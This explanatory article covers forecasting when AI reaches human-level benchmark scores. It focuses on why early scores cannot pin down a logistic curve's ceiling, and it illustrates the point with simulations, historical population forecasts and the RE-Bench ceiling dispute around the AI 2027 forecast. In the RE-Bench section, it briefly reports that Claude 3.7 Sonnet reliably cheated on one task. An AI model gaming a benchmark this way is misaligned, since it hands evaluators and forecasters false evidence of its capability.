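# Forecasting when AI reaches human-level benchmark scores: the problem of the unknown ceiling

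## Benchmark scores, S-shaped curves and ceilings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. One example is FrontierMath, built by the research group Epoch AI. According to the group's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, it has 300 mathematics problems, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to questions that would challenge Fields Medal winners. An AI system attempts every task, and its score is the percentage it gets right. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare scores from different years, and forecasters can fit a curve to them and extend it to estimate when AI will match human experts. They often choose an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The estimated date depends on the ceiling, the score at which the curve levels off, but forecasters working from early scores know less about the ceiling than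 about any other part of the curve.

### From model releases to a frontier score

Forecasters mostly track the frontier score, which is the best score any AI system has reached on a benchmark by a given date, rather than the average model's score. Most new models don't beat the existing record, so a plot of the frontier score over time rises in steps and never falls.

Running records contain few data points. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but the running record for each of five well-known benchmarks had only seven to ten points. The scores are also noisy. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25 percent under the usual limit on how much text the model may process, and 29 percent with a limit ten times as high.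 GPT-5 had hit the usual limit on only 3 percent of the problems, so part of the gap is probably chance. A running record also favours lucky runs, because they are more likely to set records.

### What counts as human level

To get a date, a forecaster also needs a threshold h, the score that AI has to reach. A human-level threshold depends on which humans took the test and how their answers were combined.

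Human level can mean the level of the average person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It can also mean the median expert, the middle score in a group of specialists, although the published figure may be a mean instead. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the average for domain experts at about 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The most demanding definition is the best expert. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in designing experiments, has at least two specialists from a pool of 24 attempt each task and uses the better attempt as the human baseline.

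The choice of human baseline can decide whether AI has already reached human level. Epoch AI put about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists into eight teams and gave them four and a half hours for 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19 percent of the problems, and 35 percent were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22 percent, which is above the first figure and below the second. The competition had a larger share of hard problems than the full benchmark, and correcting for that raised the two human figures to about 30 and 52 percent. But the same correction would have given o4-mini 37 percent on the full benchmark, and it actually scored 19 percent. Epoch AI therefore doubted the method and settled for a human baseline somewhere between 30 and 50 percent.

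ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, has a gap of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in the final set was solved by at least two members of the public. But *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes test sessions in which only 62 percent of individual attempts succeeded, though these sessions included many candidate tasks that the designers later dropped. If a forecaster sets the threshold at the panel's combined score of 100 percent, a curve that levels off at 100 percent will approach the threshold but never reach it.

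Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI systems that handle images, and 52 of them gave no human score.

### The logistic curve

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic curve:

score(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the date and L is the ceiling, the level the curve approaches and never passes. The midpoint t0 is the date when the score is half of L, and also the inflection point, where the curve stops speeding up and starts slowing. The growth rate k sets how steep the curve is. Well before the midpoint, the score multiplies by about exp(k) each year, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k years. With a ceiling of 100 percent, a growth rate of 1 per year and a midpoint at the start of 2026, the score is 12 percent at the start of 2024, 27 percent at the start of 2025, 50 in 2026, 73 in 2027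 and 88 in 2028.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) writes the same curve as a rule for growth, in which the score y rises at every moment at the rate k × y × (1 − y/L). The first part, k × y, would by itself give exponential growth, and the bracket slows that growth as y approaches L. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and has little effect, so early scores carry little information about L.

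Ecologists call L the carrying capacity because the curve began as a model of population growth, published by the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst in 1838. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) recounts that Verhulst passed the curve through the Belgian population figures for 1815, 1830 and 1845 and got a limit of 6.6 million. Two years later, he used a different formula for the slowing of growth and got 9.5 million. Both estimates were too low, as Belgium had 10.2 million people when Cramer wrote.

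### Three things that go by the name of ceiling

In talk about benchmarks, "ceiling" can mean the arithmetic maximum of the score. This is 100 percent, and nobody has to estimate it.

A ceiling can also mean the attainable maximum, the highest score a perfect system could get. This is below 100 percent when some questions have a wrong answer key or no clear answer. At FrontierMath's release, Epoch AI estimated that 7 percent of the problems were faulty, which would put the attainable maximum near 93 percent. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and five deleted problems out of roughly 300 in those three tiers. Some of the corrected problems may already have been answerable, but the old attainable maximum was probably well below 93 percent.

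A ceiling can also mean the level at which today's systems stall, even though a better system could score higher. Epoch AI tried to measure this kind of ceiling in October 2025 by running GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29 percent of the problems in a single run and 46 percent at least once in the 32 runs. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5, so it looked as though GPT-5 would stall below 50 percent however often it tried. Counting every problem solved in any run on file, by any model, raised the figure to 57 percent, and a rough extrapolation put the limit for all of those models together at 70 percent.

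That limit applied to the models of the day, as the title of the analysis stated. Eleven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98 percent on the benchmark's revised Tier 4. The 70 percent estimate had not covered Tier 4, which is the hardest set of problems.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish stagnation from saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. A benchmark has stagnated when the top systems score too close together to tell apart. It is saturated when those scores are also near the ceiling, the highest attainable score. The researchers admit that the two are hard to distinguish in practice because reliable estimates of the ceiling are rare. Their own index uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, which makes it easy to compute for all 60 benchmarks they studied, but that score can be far below the ceiling.

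### Which ceiling a fitted curve estimates

Fitting a logistic curve to frontier scores over time gives a single number for the ceiling, L, but doesn't show what kind of ceiling it is. If the forecaster fixes L at 100 percent, it is simply the maximum possible score, regardless of the data. If L is estimated from the data instead, it is the level at which the recorded scores seem to be flattening out, and its meaning depends on why they are flattening.

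When the best AI systems can answer nearly all the answerable questions on a benchmark, the fitted L can be a fair estimate of the highest attainable score. Earlier, a bend in the curve may only mean that one method of building AI systems is running out of gains. The fitted L then estimates that method's plateau, and it holds only until someone finds a better method. Scores recorded over several years usually come from several methods, each with its own plateau, and an L fitted to all the scores may not match any of those plateaus.

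A fitted ceiling can also be higher than the maximum possible score. The S-shaped curve that Krakauer selected for HumanEval, a programming benchmark, levels off at 104 percent. On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, a straight line, which has no ceiling, scored better than both S-shaped candidates on a measure that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters.

### Why scores flatten when ability does not

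Even if an AI system's underlying ability grew by the same amount every year, its benchmark score would eventually flatten because it cannot exceed 100 percent. The questions also differ in difficulty, so a system that has solved the easy and medium ones can improve its score only by solving the hard ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this into a formula:

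score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the system scores 50 percent. With α set to 1, raising C from there one unit at a time lifts the score to 73, 88, 95 and then 98 percent, which are gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points.

If C rises in a straight line over time, which is roughly what Ho and colleagues found for frontier models, the formula becomes a logistic curve in calendar time with L at 100 percent. Its growth rate k is α times the yearly gain in C, and its midpoint is the date when C overtakes D. The scores then follow a complete S-curve even though C keeps rising at the same rate. The upper bend comes from the scale's 100 percent limit, so a forecaster would be wrong to read it as a slowdown in AI progress.

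A bend far below 100 percent is harder to explain this way. Steady progress could still cause one if the questions fell into an easy group and a much harder group, because the score would stall once models had solved the easy group and climb again later. Otherwise, the more likely causes are faulty questions or a plateau in present methods.

### Two kinds of identifiability

A parameter such as L is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine it exactly. It is practically identifiable if the available data, given their noise and number, narrow it to a useful range. A model's parameters can be structurally identifiable without being practically identifiable, as Alsammani (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*. This happens easily with the logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues note that three noise-free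 values are enough to determine L, k and t0 if the process really is logistic. However, a handful of noisy early scores is consistent with a wide range of values for L.

The word "useful" matters in that definition because a finite confidence interval can still be too wide to forecast with. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, require only that the interval be finite. In one example in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), early and middle data from a logistic curve gave an extremely wide confidence region for the carrying capacity (the curve's ceiling), yet the carrying capacity still counted as identifiable.

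### Data and assumption in a forecast date

The crossing date is the date at which the fitted curve reaches the threshold h. For a logistic curve, a little algebra splits it into two parts:

crossing date = (date at which the early exponential growth, continued without a brake, would reach h) + (1/k) × ln(L / (L − h))

The first part depends on the early scores, and the second is the delay that the ceiling adds. With a threshold of 70 percent (about the expert average on GPQA Diamond), a growth rate of 1 per year and the same early growth in each case, a ceiling of 100 percent delays the crossing by 1.2 years. A ceiling of 80 percent delays it by 2.1 years, and one of 72 percent by 3.6 years. If the ceiling is 70 percent or lower, the curve never reaches the threshold. So for any published forecast of this kind, it is worth asking how much of the date comes from the data and how much from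 the ceiling the forecaster assumed.

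## Why early scores cannot fix the ceiling: a simulated benchmark

Early scores carry little information about the ceiling because of the algebra of the logistic curve. A simulated benchmark with 500 questions shows how much this affects a forecast.

### An exponential with a small correction

Well before the midpoint, the term exp(−k(t − t0)) in the logistic formula is much larger than 1, so the 1 beside it hardly matters. Dropping the 1 leaves

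score(t) ≈ A × exp(kt), where A = L × exp(−k × t0)

This is exponential growth with two parameters, the level A and the growth rate k, and early scores can determine both. The ceiling L and the midpoint t0 appear only inside A, and many pairs of them give the same A. At a growth rate of 1 per year, for example, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint about eight months later gives nearly the same early scores. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023), on models of tumour growth, uses a logistic curve fitted to data from the exponential phase as its example of data that are insufficient for the model.

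The approximation drops a small correction, and that correction is the only trace the ceiling leaves in early scores. If E stands for the exponential A × exp(kt), the exact logistic curve is

1/score = 1/E + 1/L

The score therefore falls short of E by a fraction of E equal to exactly score/L. With a ceiling of 100 percent and a score of 5 percent, the shortfall is 5 percent of E, or about a quarter of a percentage point.

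In the same equation, with A and k fixed, raising the ceiling L by one point raises the score by about (score/L)² points. If the ceiling is 100 percent, that is 0.01 points at a score of 10 percent, 0.25 points at 50 percent and 0.81 points at 90 percent.

### Ceilings of 50 and 100 percent compared

Suppose two curves have the same A and k, but one levels off at 100 percent and the other at 50 percent. The table compares them at three moments. The last column gives the standard error of a score on a 500-question test, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/500, where p is the share of questions the system answers correctly under the higher ceiling.

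| Exponential without a ceiling | Score with ceiling 100% | Score with ceiling 50% | Gap in points | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 2.2 |

At a growth rate of 1 per year, the second row comes eight months after the first, and the third comes 2.3 years after the first. In the first row, the gap between the curves is smaller than the standard error of a single score. In the second, it is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The gap is unmistakable only in the third row, when one curve has reached its inflection point and the other is two thirds of the way to its ceiling.

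Real frontier scores scatter more than this, because companies release models at irregular intervals and testers use different settings.

### Why an unknown growth rate makes it worse

Both curves in the comparison had the same growth rate, but a forecaster has to estimate the growth rate and the ceiling from the same few scores. A lower ceiling slows the curve sooner, and a slightly higher growth rate can make up for that.

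A curve with a ceiling of 100 percent and a growth rate of 1 gives scores of 2.4, 4.8, 9.1 and 16.7 percent at four points spaced eight months apart. A curve with a ceiling of 50 percent and a growth rate of 1.11 gives 2.4, 4.8, 9.3 and 16.5 percent at the same points. The largest difference is about 0.2 points, compared with 2.4 points when the growth rates are equal. The benchmark would need roughly 34,000 questions instead of 500 to have an even chance of ruling out the lower ceiling at the usual 95 percent level.

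Waiting separates the two curves better than adding questions does. Eight months after the last score, the curves are at 29 and 26 percent, and eight months later they are at 44 and 35 percent. But by then the higher curve has almost reached its midpoint, and much of the period the forecaster wanted to predict has passed.

### How the ceiling enters the date

An unknown ceiling does more damage to some forecasts than to others. On a logistic curve, the quantity ln(score/(L − score)) rises in a straight line with slope k. To get from the present score y0 to the threshold h, it has to rise from ln(y0/(L − y0)) to ln(h/(L − h)). Dividing the difference by k gives the waiting time:

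T = (1/k) × ln[ h(L − y0) / (y0(L − h)) ]

Suppose the present score is 10 percent, the growth rate is 1 per year and the threshold is 80 percent. A ceiling of 100 percent gives a wait of 3.6 years, a ceiling of 90 percent gives 4.2 years, and one of 85 percent gives 4.8 years. At 81 percent the wait is 6.3 years, and at 80.1 percent it is 8.6 years. As the ceiling L falls towards the threshold h, each halving of the gap between them adds about eight months, so the wait grows without limit.

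The ceiling matters much less with a threshold of 20 percent. The wait is 0.81 years under a ceiling of 100 percent and 0.98 years under a ceiling of 50 percent, a difference of two months. When the ceiling is far above the threshold, L − y0 and L − h are nearly equal and cancel, which leaves roughly (1/k) × ln(h/y0). The date then depends on the growth rate and the present score, both of which can be estimated well from early data.

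Forecasts of expert-level AI often use high thresholds, such as the expert average on GPQA Diamond, so they usually resemble the first example. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had to guess a ceiling to extrapolate scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

Under the formula, a forecaster who gives even a 5 percent chance to ceilings at or below the threshold gets an infinite average waiting time. The forecaster can still report the median waiting time, or the chance of a crossing by some stated year.

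### Profile likelihood

A profile likelihood is a standard way to show how precisely data determine a single parameter, in this case the ceiling L. The likelihood of a set of parameter values measures how probable the observed data would be if those values were true. To plot the profile, a forecaster tries many values of L, adjusts the other parameters to get the best fit for each one, and records the likelihood of that fit. A sharp peak means that the data narrow L to a small range, and a flat stretch means that many values of L fit about equally well.

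Fit is usually measured by how far the log-likelihood falls below that of the best fit. Liu, Maini and Baker (2025) give the standard cut-off in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*. Values of L whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best fit's form an approximate 95 percent confidence interval.

Simpson and Baker (2024), in *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models*, explain the method with a hot object cooling in a room. The cooling curve flattens at the room's temperature, just as benchmark scores flatten at their ceiling. They simulated 11 noisy readings over 100 minutes for an object that started at 180°C in a room at 20°C. The best estimate of the room temperature was 25.4°C, and the profile had a single clear peak. When they fixed the room temperature at 10°C, even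 the best cooling rate left the log-likelihood 5.78 below the peak, far outside the cut-off. The method worked because the readings covered almost the whole descent, ending when the simulated object was only about one degree warmer than the room.

The four benchmark scores, 2.4, 4.8, 9.1 and 16.7 percent, cover only the start of the rise. The next table gives their profile, using these exact scores and the standard errors of a 500-question test.

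| Ceiling fixed at | Best growth rate per year | Log-likelihood below the best fit | Years from the last score to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58 | 1.0 | never |
| 30% | 1.28 | 0.2 | never |
| 50% | 1.11 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.2 |
| no ceiling | 0.91 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Every row lies within the cut-off of 1.92. A ceiling of 20 percent, barely above the last score, is compatible with the data, and so is an exponential that never levels off. The scores show little more than that the ceiling is above those already reached. With a little noise in the scores, a program that fits L could return almost any of these ceilings as its best estimate, and the forecast of when scores reach 40 percent would change from one year to never.

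The standard error that curve-fitting software usually prints next to each estimate can mislead here. The software calculates it from the curvature of the likelihood at the best fit. Liu and colleagues point out that this shortcut assumes the log-likelihood is roughly parabolic, and that this assumption fails when the data cannot identify the parameter.

Browning and Simpson (2022), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, got a similar one-sided result for tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells that grow and then stop. They simulated the radius with a detailed model of how nutrients reach the cells and fitted a logistic curve. With 22 measurements spread over 21 days, the profile gave both a lower and an upper limit for the maximum radius. When they instead took 22 measurements in the first five days and cut the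 noise to a tenth, which kept the precision of the growth rate about the same, the profile gave only a lower limit for the maximum radius.

The simulation is a hard case because the early measurements contain no slowdown for any method to find. The spheroid grows exactly exponentially until its radius reaches 120 micrometres, and on day five the radius is about 53 micrometres. The radius finally levels off near 320 micrometres.

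### When the ceiling comes into view

Sandberg and colleagues simulated a situation closer to a benchmark forecaster's. They took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1, and drew five noisy points from before its inflection point, the last with a true value of 0.27. They then estimated the ceiling with a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (a spread of values considered plausible beforehand) and reweights it according to the data. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate.

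The second average looks accurate in large part because of the prior, which treated all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely and so already averaged 1, the correct answer, before any data came in. The researchers also warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest, and a forecaster has only one trial. However, their simulated noise was large for a benchmark. Its standard deviation was 0.05, or five points on a 100-point scale, more than twice the sampling error of a 500-question test at such scores.

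They also found that when they refitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as new cases came in, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real inflection point arrived. Because a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, early estimates of the ceiling tended towards twice the current level. For a benchmark with a frontier score of 30 percent, this tendency would produce an estimated ceiling of about 60 percent, and so a forecast that AI will never reach an expert score of 70 percent.

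More data help estimate the ceiling only if they come from late enough on the curve. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis by Daly and others in which early data were sensitive to the growth rate and largely insensitive to the ceiling, while the reverse held past the inflection point.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* illustrates both halves of this pattern. Its logistic curve describes coral regrowing on a reef, with a ceiling just under 80 percent of the area. The earliest simulated measurements are from when coral covers about 8 percent, and the researchers suggest that these may provide no information about the ceiling. But when they left the early measurements out, they could not determine both the growth rate and the starting cover from the middle and late ones.

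*Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a curve a forecaster has to see. It proposes a practical identifiability index, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the upper to the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval. An index of 1 means the upper end is ten times the lower end. The paper calls a parameter tightly constrained if its index is below 0.1, and poorly constrained if it is 1 or more.

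One of their models is a generalised logistic curve for the total number of cases in an epidemic, with an extra parameter that allows growth slower than exponential. For each setting, they simulated 500 noisy datasets and fitted the model to the first 20 time steps, then to the first 30, and so on up to 90. To get each confidence interval, they generated 300 further datasets from the fitted curve and refitted the model to each.

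The growth rate became tightly constrained before new cases peaked, which is the inflection point in total cases. Constraining the final size of the epidemic, this model's ceiling, generally required data from near the peak or later. The index for the final size dropped below 1 only after about 50 to 60 time steps. With noisier data, the interval for the final size could even widen as the curve began to slow, but it shrank sharply once the fit included data from after the peak.

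Karami and colleagues also applied the model to daily influenza cases in San Francisco in 1918. They restricted the final size to between 28,310 and 30,000, a range based on the total for the whole epidemic. This was reasonable because they were studying the other parameters, but a forecaster in the middle of the epidemic would not have had that range.

Their cut-offs don't carry over well to benchmarks, where the possible range is narrow from the start. If the frontier score is 17 percent, the ceiling must lie between 17 and 100 percent, and that range already has an index of 0.77. An interval from 80 to 100 percent has an index just under 0.1, so it would count as tightly constrained. But in the earlier example with a threshold of 80 percent, a ceiling in that interval could mean anything from a 3.6-year wait to no crossing at all.

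Narrow intervals can also miss the true value more often than they should. At the longest windows, Karami and colleagues classed 104 combinations of model, parameter and noise as tightly constrained. In 27 of them, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 90 percent of the time.

### A brake that early scores may not contain

All these calculations assume that the forecaster has chosen a suitable type of curve. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of *Sigmoids behaving badly*, argues in the blog post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that this choice is the harder part of the problem. He splits growth into a growth term and a damping term, which acts as a brake:

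rate of growth = k × y × H(y)

On the logistic curve, H(y) is 1 − y/L, which falls in a straight line to 0 at the ceiling. It therefore holds back growth from the start, though only very slightly at first.

Real damping may not work this way. Armstrong drew several curves with different damping terms, all with the same level and slope at the starting point. One had less early damping than the logistic curve, one had more, and one had none until late. The curves looked much alike near the starting point, then spread far apart.

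Sandberg and colleagues give an extreme case, H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), in which growth is purely exponential until y reaches half the ceiling and braking starts only after that. They plotted such curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and any two coincide exactly until the lower one reaches half its ceiling. A forecaster could not tell them apart even with an unlimited number of noise-free scores from below that point. The ceiling is therefore structurally non-identifiable from early data, and a longer test or more models would not help. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve anyway will get an estimate of the ceiling, but that estimate comes from the assumption that early and late braking lie on one straight line. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

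A brake can appear late for ordinary reasons. Early figures for a new technology come from enthusiasts, while the final level depends on more reluctant buyers, who may behave quite differently. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated infections in a population split into two groups, with 10 percent of people in one and 90 percent in the other. Two versions with different immunity levels and incubation periods produced the same case curve for 18 days, then diverged strongly.

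A benchmark that mixes easy questions with much harder ones has the same structure, since its early scores come almost entirely from the easy ones. Faulty questions can be just as hard to detect from early scores. If they are spread evenly over the test, they lower every score by the same proportion, just as a slightly smaller A would. In such cases, information about the ceiling has to come from another source, such as an audit of the questions.

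### The United States at 197 million

Early in 1920, the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed published a logistic curve for the population of the United States, with a ceiling of about 197 million. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* recounts that they fitted it to the censuses from 1790 to 1910 because the 1920 results were not yet available.

A logistic curve with that ceiling, drawn through the counts for 1790 and 1910, gives 23.2 million people for 1850, close to the 23.19 million in Texas A&M's *U.S. Population Data*. The curve also stayed close to the counts for several decades after 1910. It gives 122 million for 1930 and 149 million for 1950, compared with counts of 122.8 and 151.3 million. But it gives only 159 million for 1960, when the census counted 179.3 million. By 1970 the population was 203.2 million, above the supposed ceiling.

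Pearl and Reed's ceiling was 2.1 times the last count they had, and their inflection point lay just beyond that count, much as Sandberg and colleagues would expect. Texas A&M fitted a logistic curve to the censuses up to 2000 and got a ceiling of 442.5 million. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the faster growth after 1930 to the United States being an open system, unlike the world as a whole.

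For about thirty years, the wrong ceiling caused little error in Pearl and Reed's curve. The curve would have given nearly the right date for a population of 120 million, but no date for 200 million, which was above its ceiling.

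## RE-Bench in the AI 2027 forecast: a guessed ceiling

RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Unlike most benchmarks, it has no maximum score that a forecaster could use as the ceiling, because a better solution can always score higher. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extrapolated RE-Bench scores for the scenario *AI 2027* and assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. It predicted that AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human engineers, sometime in 2026.

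### The RE-Bench scale

Each task starts from working code, which a person or an AI system has a limited time to improve. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists two tasks about making a program run faster, three about lowering a model's loss (a measure of its errors) and two about raising a win rate. In one of the speed tasks, the starting script takes 300 seconds to fine-tune a language model, and a human engineer's reference solution takes 94 seconds.

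Seconds, losses and win rates can't be averaged directly, so METR converts each result to a common scale, on which the starting code scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1, and then averages over the tasks. Anyone who beats the reference solutions scores above 1.

METR also had about 70 skilled engineers attempt the tasks. Their median score was 0.05 after two hours on a task and 0.66 after eight. The 90th percentile after eight hours was 1.22, and taking the best of eight such runs gave 1.27.

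AI systems usually get many short attempts at each task, and the best one counts. At the end of 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record of 0.61, based on 128 half-hour attempts per task. That was close to the median engineer's eight-hour score. The AI's attempts cost $1,300, compared with $1,500 for the engineer.

### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods, the benchmarks-and-gaps model, starts from the date when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench. They call this saturation, although 1.5 is below their own estimates of the highest attainable score.

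An AI system that scored 1.5 would still be some way from a superhuman coder. RE-Bench tasks take hours rather than months, involve little existing code and mostly come with a scoring program that the AI can consult as it works. The model therefore adds the time needed to close seven gaps between the benchmark and real work. The table shows the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch provided the estimates in the last column.

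| Gap to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large existing codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no scoring program | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

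A simulation then draws values from the ranges around these medians and shortens the total, assuming that AI will speed up AI research along the way. In April 2025, its median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The gaps start only after AI reaches 1.5 on RE-Bench, so a delay in reaching that score delays everything after it.

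### Where 1.5 and 2.0 came from

For the RE-Bench stage, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve with a floor of 0 to the record scores on five of the seven tasks, with a budget of 16 hours per task. They left out one task because AI systems could succeed at it by luck, which would inflate a score based on the best of many attempts, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

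AI 2027 drew the ceiling from a normal distribution instead of estimating it from the RE-Bench scores. The distribution had a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so about two thirds of the ceilings fell between 1.75 and 2.25. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

The threshold came from a table of estimated ceilings for the individual tasks, published with the benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic took the midpoint of each estimate, got an average of 1.67, and set the threshold a little lower, at 1.5, to make sure AI could reach it. They judged that the best human could average about 1.5 with eight hours per task.

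Binksmith and colleagues, who include Lifland, suggest a likely reason why the curve levels off at 2.0 if the estimated ceilings averaged only 1.67. They describe the task ceilings as estimates for people with one week per task. They put the highest achievable average at 1.5 to 1.8 within a week and at around 2.0 with no time limit.

But the scores on the curve came from AI systems with 16 hours per task. An AI system writes code faster than a person does, but its training runs take just as long, so a ceiling meant for unlimited time looks too high for 16-hour attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that getting beyond about 1.5 would "likely be very difficult" in practice.

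The chance that AI never reaches the threshold depends heavily on where the distribution is centred. With a mean of 2.0, about 2 percent of the distribution lies below 1.5. With a mean of 1.67 and the same spread, that share would be 25 percent.

### The dispute over the ceiling

In mid-2025 a computational physicist, writing under a pseudonym, published a long critique of the forecast and its code. The critic copied the RE-Bench scores from the published graph and fitted the ceiling along with the curve's other parameters. The fitted ceiling was close to the scores that AI had already reached. Taken literally, this meant that RE-Bench progress was almost over and AI would never reach a score of 1.5.

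The critic didn't believe that either, and intended the fit to show that the ceiling couldn't be inferred from the early scores and that Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed one with almost no evidence.

The critic also objected to their sensitivity test. Lifland and Jurkovic had written that the ceiling made little difference to the forecast, because changing it by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. But they tried only ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all well above the threshold. With a ceiling of 1.4, the forecast score would never have reached the threshold. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added the words "within this range" to their statement.

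Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2027*. He argued that the ceiling should be the forecaster's estimate of the highest achievable performance. He said a fitted ceiling of 0.5 deserved no weight, because the reference solutions already score 1.0 and there was reason to think much better ones were possible. He accepted that 2.0 was a guess, or "with more positive connotation" an estimate, but thought using it was better than not fitting a curve at all.

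The fitted ceiling can be 0.5 even though the AI record was already about 0.6, because a fitted curve runs between noisy scores rather than through each of them. A couple of flat scores at the end are enough to make the curve level off.

The estimate of 0.5 for the highest attainable score was certainly too low. Lifland could have made a stronger case by citing the best of eight human runs, which averaged 1.27. But the human scores don't rule out a plateau in current AI methods well below human performance. Lifland's argument shows how high scores can go, while the forecast also depended on AI getting most of the way there without a long stall.

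### Two scores and seven ceilings

An invented series helps show what each side got right. Suppose the record score is 0.3 one year and 0.6 the next, and the threshold is 1.5. For any ceiling above 0.6, exactly one logistic curve with a floor of 0 passes through both scores. The table uses the waiting-time formula from the simulated benchmark to show whether and when seven of these curves reach the threshold.

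| Ceiling | Growth rate per year | Score one year later | Years from 0.6 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 2.2 |
| 1.75 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.6 |
| 1.67 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 2.9 |
| 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 3.4 |
| 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 5.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 0.94 | never |

All seven curves fit the two scores perfectly, so the scores can't be used to choose between ceilings. This supports the critic's view that the ceiling of 2.0 didn't come from the data. It also supports Lifland's view that a forecaster has to use outside information. A ceiling of 0.7 would fit just as well, but nobody who had seen the human scores would think it was the highest attainable score.

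The last column shows why the sensitivity test was reassuring. Lowering the ceiling from 2.25 to 2.0 adds about 0.2 years, and lowering it from 2.0 to 1.75 adds about 0.4, close to the half-year that Lifland and Jurkovic reported. Lowering it from 1.75 to 1.51, a slightly smaller step, adds 2.9 years, and at 1.50 the wait becomes infinite.

For the same reason, the uncertainty in the published graph looked modest. In the invented series, Lifland and Jurkovic's distribution of ceilings gives an 80 percent interval of 1.9 to 2.9 years. The interval on the graph was also about a year wide, from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic warned that it reflected only their uncertainty about the ceiling, but it understated even that if 2.0 was too high. If the same distribution were centred on 1.67, the median wait would be 2.9 years and the upper end of the 80 percent interval would be "never".

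Waiting a year for another score wouldn't help much. By then the seven curves are between 0.94 and 1.04, so a difference of 0.1 separates a two-year wait from no crossing at all. If a forecaster fits the ceiling to three scores, 0.3, 0.6 and the new one, it swings wildly:

| Third score | Ceiling of the curve through all three scores |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 1.2 | none (exponential growth) |

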